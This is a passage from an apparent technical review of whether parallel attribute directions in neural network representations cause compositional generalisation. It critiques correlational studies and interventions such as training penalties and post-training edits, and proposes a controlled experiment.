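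With 50 possible tokens and 10,000 training examples, a transformer learned inputs with high k much sooner than inputs with low k. On uncovered inputs, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long it trained. At k = 1, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test input that combined familiar steps, but a single shared context was too little evidence in practice.

Chang and colleagues also prove that, with n possible tokens, full coverage requires the number of examples to grow roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k = 2, the formula gives an exponent of 2.25, and they measured 2.26. The measured exponent stayed about the same as they enlarged the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

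Here, inputs with the same intermediate value had similar hidden vectors, and the similarity increased with k. This pattern broke down in a variant where the second token also feeds directly into the last step. After 36,000 passes through the data, the transformer reached 96% on unseen combinations, but it had formed a separate cluster for each setting of the second token instead of a common representation of the intermediate value. So a trained transformer can generalise without context-independent geometry, although this one's training data contained about 80% of all possible combinations.

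Coverage doesn't explain everything either. We can apply it loosely to the coloured solids. If every colour belongs to either cubes or cylinders, spheres are the only shape on which a cube colour and a cylinder colour can be compared, so k is 1. That fits the failure with eight colours, where del Río and colleagues' network got 0.6% of held-out shapes right. But the network did well with 216 colours, and k is still 1 there. Having many colours that are all evidence for the same rule seems to help, and k doesn't measure that.

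### Shifts outside the score's reach

The cases in this section all involve new combinations of familiar values in inputs of a familiar form. A parallelism score is even less relevant to other kinds of distribution shift.

A shift from red to green that is the same for every shape doesn't determine where purple will be. When Montero and colleagues (2021) left every object in the right half of the picture out of training, all their models failed. But whether a value is new can depend on how it is described. The simplified Slot Attention model could redraw shapes it had never seen, with an error of 2.5 for one new shape compared with 1.7 for familiar ones. Those shapes consisted entirely of familiar edges and corners, so at that level they were new combinations. With six of the twelve shapes missing, the error rose to 6.4.

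Longer inputs add positions and steps that the network may never have handled. The score compares inputs that differ in one attribute and are otherwise matched, so it doesn't test whether the network can handle these additions. The theories of Lippl and Stachenfeld and of Chang and colleagues also cover only fixed-length inputs.

Relations depend on which object plays which role. A picture of a person on a cat and a picture of a cat on a person contain the same two things, so the sum of "person" and "cat" is identical for both. Uselis and colleagues introduce their paper with this pair of pictures, but they acknowledge that lists of attribute values don't capture relations. Chang and colleagues describe a related failure in language models that learn "B is a parent of A" but can't infer "A is a child of B", because nothing in the training data shows that the two forms are interchangeable.

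Binding attributes to objects is the most awkward case, because ideal geometry can be a disadvantage. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors of its objects. In the rectangle, a red cube and a green cylinder give (0, 0) + (2, 3) = (2, 3), and a red cylinder and a green cube give (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3), so the two scenes are indistinguishable. Any perfect additive fit has this problem, because the difference between the two sums is the interaction that such a fit rules out. If the green cylinder has a third coordinate of 2 and the other objects have 0, the parallelism score for shape drops to 0.71, but the sums become (2, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 0), which distingu-ishes the scenes. A transformer that keeps a separate vector for each object avoids this problem until it combines them.

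## Testing whether the geometry causes the generalisation

A correlation between parallel attribute directions and accuracy on held-out combinations could have at least three explanations. The parallel directions may cause the accuracy. Learning a general solution may produce parallel directions as a by-product. Or some feature of the training, such as more varied data, may increase both parallelism and accuracy separately. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that changes the geometry directly.

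Anyone who hopes to improve a network by making its directions more parallel needs to know whether parallel directions cause generalisation or whether both come from a common cause. The answer also matters to anyone who applies the score to a new kind of network, because a correlation that comes from a common cause can disappear when that cause no longer varies. It may not matter to someone who only wants to rank similar networks.

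### What would count as a cause

A stable direction in a network may have no effect on what the network does. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that "Cosine similarity measures geometry, not computation". *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) likewise points out that a network doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from it.

A parallelism score can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Take the earlier rectangle with the green cylinder raised to (2, 3, 2), which has a shape score of 0.71. If one layer multiplies the third number by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10 before using it, every output stays the same, but the score measured between the two layers falls to 0.10. If the first layer divides and the next multiplies, the score rises to 0.995. So the score itself can't cause the network's behaviour, but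 the position of the vectors relative to whatever the next layer reads from them might.

Researchers can intervene during training or after it. During training, they can add a penalty that favours a certain geometry and compare the result with networks trained without it. This tests whether the geometry leads to a better network, but the penalty may change other things too. After training, they can edit the hidden vectors or disable a component and see how the answers change. An edit is much more precise, but it only shows how a finished network uses its vectors.

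### Two quantities that rise together

Ito and colleagues repeatedly measured parallelism and accuracy on unseen tasks while training small feedforward networks on simpler exercises. They found a correlation of 0.88 between the two and concluded that the representations "directly facilitated" generalisation.

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. For example, if one grows in proportion to training time and the other in proportion to its square, their correlation over evenly spaced moments is about 0.97.

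Comparing networks that practised different exercises is more informative. The table gives each group's accuracy on all 64 three-rule tasks, where guessing would score 25%.

| Practice | Accuracy on the 64 tasks | Parallelism compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | – |
| Single rules | 31.5% | Significantly higher |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6% | Significantly higher |
| Single rules, then pairs | 92.2% | No significant increase |

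Between the last two rows, accuracy rises by almost 22 percentage points without a significant rise in parallelism. The published test statistics imply about 20 networks per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The test could have missed a small rise in parallelism, but a rise of about 3.5 standard deviations, like the one in accuracy, would have been obvious. Something other than the measured parallelism must explain most of the last improvement.

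Ito and colleagues also reversed the order of the exercises, so that the networks practised pairs of rules before single rules. The networks again had to reach 99% accuracy on each set of exercises, but their accuracy on the 64 tasks dropped to chance. The comparison is useful because only the order of the exercises differs. Perhaps the single-rule practice overwrote what the networks had learned from the pairs. Ito and colleagues report only accuracy and the amount of training for the reversed networks, not parallelism scores, so we can't tell whether parallelism also fell.

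### Learning many tasks produces the geometry

Networks can develop this kind of geometry without any pressure to generalise to new combinations. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) started with five hidden quantities, which could represent properties of a berry such as its colour and shape, and scrambled them into a code with nearly 200 effective dimensions. A linear probe trained on this code using half the range of values did much worse on the other half. Johnston and Fusi then trained feedforward networks to answer random yes-or-no questions about the quantities, such as whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold.

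When there was only one question, the networks' vectors collapsed onto a line. When there were at least as many questions as quantities, probes trained on half the range generalised to the other half. This also happened when the networks learned from rewards instead of correct answers.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a related result for any system that receives noisy measurements and gives the correct probability for each yes-or-no answer. Suppose the question is whether an object is larger than some threshold, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the measurement is 0.1 above the threshold, the probability of "yes" is about 69%, and if it is 0.4 above, the probability is about 98%. The probability therefore reveals the distance from the threshold. Without noise, both probabilities would be 100%, so they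 would not reveal the distance.

If there are at least as many questions as quantities, and the questions differ enough, these distances determine every quantity. A system that answers all the questions correctly must therefore contain an estimate of the quantities. With the usual output function, a linear probe can read that estimate approximately. The directions for different quantities become orthogonal when there are many more random questions than quantities.

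Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, and on small GPT-2-style transformers. In recurrent networks with two quantities, they trained a probe on three quarters of the range and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% for a probe trained on the whole range. The transformers' directions were nearly orthogonal once there were as many questions as quantities, whereas the recurrent networks needed many more questions. Recurrent networks trained with more noise generalised better, even though they were less accurate during training.

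They also report a strong correlation between orthogonality and OOD performance, but "OOD" here means a region that was in the network's training data but not the probe's. The number of questions also affects both orthogonality and OOD performance, much as the number of colours does in the networks of del Río and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the network answers correctly and derives from this how it must represent the inputs.

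This suggests an explanation for some of the correlations in image networks. Whatever lets a network classify red cubes correctly probably also makes their vectors orderly. A blind score, which leaves out the red cubes, can still correlate with held-out accuracy through a common cause, such as the variety of the training data.

### A good predictor that works against the outcome

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a feature can predict how a model generalises without causing it. Across 270 transformers, attention on familiar strings helped predict whether a model would count brackets or check their nesting on new strings, where the two rules give different answers.

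The relevant attention heads track the depth at each position, meaning the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a properly nested string, the depth is never negative. Some heads, which we call negative-depth heads, attend to positions that break this rule. Others, which we call sign-matching heads, attend to positions whose depth has the same sign as the depth at the end of the string.

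Models with either kind of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The difference remained when Li and colleagues compared models with the same number of layers and the same strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, so depth alone doesn't explain it. In every such group where results varied, the median model without these heads did no better than the bottom quarter of models with them. The 0.73 correlation for parallelism has no comparable control.

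They then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with negative-depth heads became worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, as expected if those heads implement it. But models with sign-matching heads became better at it, so the sign-matching pattern apparently interfered with applying the rule, even though it was about as good a predictor of the rule as the negative-depth pattern.

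A possible reason is that the new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their final depth is zero. On these strings, a sign-matching head attends to positions with non-negative depth rather than to the positions that break the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new data.

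Disabling all attention at once is an imprecise test, since sign-matching heads may occur together with other heads that cause the harm. Li and colleagues also disabled one head at a time and found weaker effects in the same directions. A more serious limitation is that the surprising result holds when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When they were classified on familiar strings instead, disabling attention tended to lower accuracy on the new strings for both kinds of head, possibly because a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings became negative-depth heads on the new ones. So the patterns on familiar strings, which are the ones that allow a real forecast, are not clearly the ones that interfere with the rule.

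The experiment also shows that testing an intervention only on familiar data can be misleading. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only half a percentage point on average, so someone who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. A model's loss on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with its loss on new ones (0.24).

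This result shows that a feature can predict a transformer's generalisation, even after controlling for training settings, without contributing to it. But the features studied were attention patterns, so the result doesn't show that the same is true of parallel directions.

### Penalising vectors that don't compose

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, by An and Du, reports both a correlation and an intervention. The transformers learned a simplified version of SCAN, with commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk". An and Du define homomorphism error as the failure of a learned operator to predict the vector of a composed expression from the vectors of its parts:

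error = mean of |h(whole) − f(h(part 1), h(part 2))|²

Here h is the hidden vector at some layer and f is the operator, which they train on expressions from the training set. They use three kinds of operator, from a linear map to a small neural network, and average the three errors. They compute separate versions of the error for modifiers such as "twice" and for sequences joined by "then".

Homomorphism error can be low even when attribute directions aren't parallel. Suppose that "twice" moves the vector for "jump" from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the vector for "walk" from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The shifts are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their cosine is 0. But both vectors make the same quarter turn, so a single linear operator can predict both results perfectly. Homomorphism error is therefore a more permissive measure than a parallelism score, and results for one may not hold for the other.

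#### The correlation

An and Du trained four-layer models on commands with up to two actions, and inserted 0 to 15 meaningless tokens into the training commands. As the number of these tokens rose, the modifier error grew from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. The sequence error hardly changed. A curve fitted to the modifier error explained 73% of the variance in accuracy.

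An and Du's R² of 0.73 is higher than del Río and colleagues' result, a correlation of 0.73, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.53. But An and Du's figure comes from quadratic and cubic curves, which are more flexible than a straight line. If the plot has one point for each of the 16 noise levels, a cubic curve would explain about 20% of the variance in random data. Accuracy also varies by only about five percentage points. And the experimenters set the amount of noise, which affects both the error and the accuracy, so noise may explain the relationship between them.

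The relationship is weaker in their other comparisons. Changing the depth from one to ten layers had little effect on the error or the accuracy. Training on commands with only one action gave a higher modifier error and lower accuracy than training on commands with two, but one-action commands never contain "then", so the models had no chance to learn it.

#### What the composed vector contains

The way An and Du define the composed vector is a problem. For "jump twice", it is the average of the vector for "jump" and the vector for "twice":

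h(jump twice) = ½ × (h(jump) + h(twice))

The operator in their training penalty takes these two vectors as input. If they come from the same pass through the network, the operator only has to learn to take an average. A linear map can do this perfectly for any network, even an untrained one, and a small neural network can do it almost perfectly. Any remaining error would then measure how well the operator has been trained, not whether the transformer composes meanings.

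The measure is more informative if the operator's only input is the vector for "jump", as one of the paper's formulas implies. In these transformers, a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so adding "twice" doesn't change the vector for "jump". Half of the target is then already in the input, and the operator has to predict the other half, which is how the vector for "twice" varies with the action before it. This is reasonable to measure, but it's narrower than the measure's name suggests.

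The error also depends on the scale of the vectors. If a network halves the length of all its hidden vectors and the operator adjusts, the error falls to a quarter, but the parallelism score doesn't change.

#### The intervention

An and Du then trained a second set of models, adding the modifier error at two layers to the loss. They used the same five random seeds and the same noise levels as for the ordinary models. The penalty lowered the modifier error (p = 0.00011) and also the sequence error, which it didn't target (p = 0.001). Accuracy on the test commands also rose (p = 0.023). They plot this gain but don't report its size as a number.

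An and Du describe this as a causal effect of the representations' structure. The result is good evidence that the penalty helps, but it may help for reasons other than that structure. The penalty could shrink the hidden vectors, and it gives the network an extra pass through pairs such as "jump" and "jump twice" without the meaningless tokens. A sensible control would apply the same form of penalty to scrambled pairs, so that the operator has to predict "walk twice" from "jump". They describe no such control. All their experiments together took about half an hour on a laptop chip, so adding one would be easy.

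The test also differs from one on held-out combinations because its commands contain between 5 and 12 actions, while the training commands in the noise experiments contain at most two. A model that composes "jump" and "twice" correctly can still fail because it can't handle long inputs. An and Du list synthetic data and small models as their main limitations, but the change in length is at least as important for predicting accuracy on a held-out red cube.

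### Training for parallel shifts directly

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing parallelism directly. It uses a text version of a task from neuroscience. On each trial, the model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and learns whether it has earned money. At unannounced points, the correct answer for every word switches. After one mistake, a model that has worked out that a hidden context determines all four answers can switch its answers for the other three words, while a model that has learned each word separately has to relearn all four.

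Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the trial right after the first mistake. These sessions had higher parallelism scores for the hidden context. Just before a new word appeared, for example, the score was about 0.70 in sessions with inference and 0.60 in the others.

They then intervened to test both causal directions. When they fine-tuned models on examples of the task, without any geometric penalty, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638. This fits the idea that learning a task produces the geometry. To test the reverse, they trained models to make the contrast vectors for each variable parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the trial after the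 first mistake rose from 45% to 63%.

The penalty's effect depended on the layer. Applied to the lower layers, it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. It raised accuracy by about 17 points when applied to the middle layers and about 21 when applied to the higher layers. The lower-layer result is some evidence against the idea that any extra training of this form would help, although the penalty also raised parallelism less there, from 0.14 to 0.28.

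This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but something other than parallelism may be causing the generalisation. Computing the penalty requires sorting the trials by their hidden context, so the training gives the model information about the context that it would otherwise have to infer. A model can also raise the cosine without making the underlying shifts any more parallel. For example, doubling the length of perfectly parallel shifts could raise a noisy cosine from 0.5 to 0.8 and make the context easier to read. A penalty that only made the context easier to read, without requiring parallel shifts, would help separate these explanations.

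Parallelism also seems to be only part of what inference requires. The geometric penalty on the higher layers raised their parallelism score to about 0.87, compared with an average of 0.638 across layers after ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning produced inference in far more sessions. The task also tests whether a model can infer a hidden rule from feedback, which is quite different from recognising a red cube after training without one.

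### Editing a trained transformer

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) give an example of a precise intervention after training. They trained a small transformer, with two encoder and two decoder layers, to learn new functions from examples in its input. Suppose the examples show that B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" means "pink blue pink". S is then a function that outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again. If A means red, "A S B" should give "blue red blue". The model correctly solved 94% of test problems that combined functions and colour assignments in ways that didn't occur in training.

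Tang and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time or in groups to trace how the model applies an example to a new problem. The model keeps a symbol's identity separate from its position. It works out from the example which position each output colour came from, then looks up which symbol occupies that position in the new problem and outputs that symbol's colour.

If this account is right, swapping the position information of A and B at the right point in the network should make the model attend to blue where it would have attended to red. The swap did this. It also shifted the model's output towards the swapped colours and reduced accuracy from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the positions at random didn't produce the same systematic shift. The swap didn't change every answer because other heads perform a similar function. The researchers also found a similar circuit in a second model with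 more layers and longer problems.

So a separation between two kinds of information causally supports generalisation in this transformer. Tang and colleagues measured how well vectors cluster by position and where attention goes. They didn't compute parallelism, which would be a different kind of evidence. They also trained linear probes at every position to identify which function the model was using, and the probes did no better than chance. A parallelism score for a change of function would therefore probably have been low, even though the model applied functions to new symbols very well.

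The circuit is also very specialised. Accuracy fell to chance when the function symbol moved from second position to first, changing "A S B" to "S A B". Finding what causes a model to succeed on one set of new combinations doesn't show that it will succeed when the form of the input changes.

### Changing parallelism and nothing else

No published experiment seems to have changed the parallelism of attribute directions, kept the training data and accuracy on familiar combinations fixed, and measured accuracy on held-out combinations. The 64-colour networks of del Río and colleagues would suit this experiment because their held-out shape accuracy has room to rise or fall.

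The simplest version adds one term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (1 − parallelism score)

The score has to be computed from familiar combinations alone, or the network would be training on the held-out ones. A positive λ makes the shifts more parallel, and a negative λ makes them less parallel. Testing both matters because a penalty might help for a reason unrelated to parallelism, but that reason would probably not also make the opposite penalty harmful by a similar amount.

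The most strongly confounded data contain no familiar shifts from cube to cylinder, so one could use less confounded data or compare shifts from sphere to cube instead.

At least three controls seem necessary. Networks trained with different values of λ should have the same accuracy on familiar combinations, to within about a percentage point, because a penalty that damages ordinary learning would make the result hard to interpret. The lengths of the shifts and the amount of noise should also stay the same, so that a higher cosine can't be due merely to a clearer signal. Finally, some networks should be trained with a scrambled penalty that uses the same labels but pairs the wrong shifts, for example by making the shift from red cubes to red cylinders parallel to the shift from green cubes to green spheres. If the scrambled penalty improves generalisation as much as the real one, the improvement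 doesn't depend on pairing the right shifts.

The network could also satisfy the penalty by adding a large coordinate that changes in the same way for every colour but that no later layer uses. Checking each coordinate's contribution to the cosine would catch the most obvious cases. One could also delete the coordinates that contribute most and see whether the network's answers change.

The experiment could be small. Networks with the same settings differ by only about one percentage point, so five with the penalty and five without would give about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, as long as the penalty doesn't increase that spread. Del Río and colleagues' correlation would suggest a much larger difference if it were causal.

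An edit after training could then test whether the network uses the parallel arrangement. In the earlier example, the green cube is at (5, 1), the green cylinder is at (5, 4) and the red cylinder is at (2, 4). The held-out red cube is misplaced at (3, 4), on the cylinder side of the boundary. Moving the red cube to (2, 1) completes the rectangle and makes the two shape shifts parallel. A correct answer after this move wouldn't show that parallelism matters, because the move also puts the red cube on the cube side of the boundary.

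The comparison case moves the red cube to (4, 1) instead. This point is as far from (3, 4) as (2, 1) is, and equally far on the cube side, but the cosine between the two shape shifts is only 0.83. If the network performs better with the red cube at (2, 1) than at (4, 1) across many such combinations, its later layers depend on the parallel arrangement. If it performs equally well with both, the later layers only need the red cube to be on the correct side.
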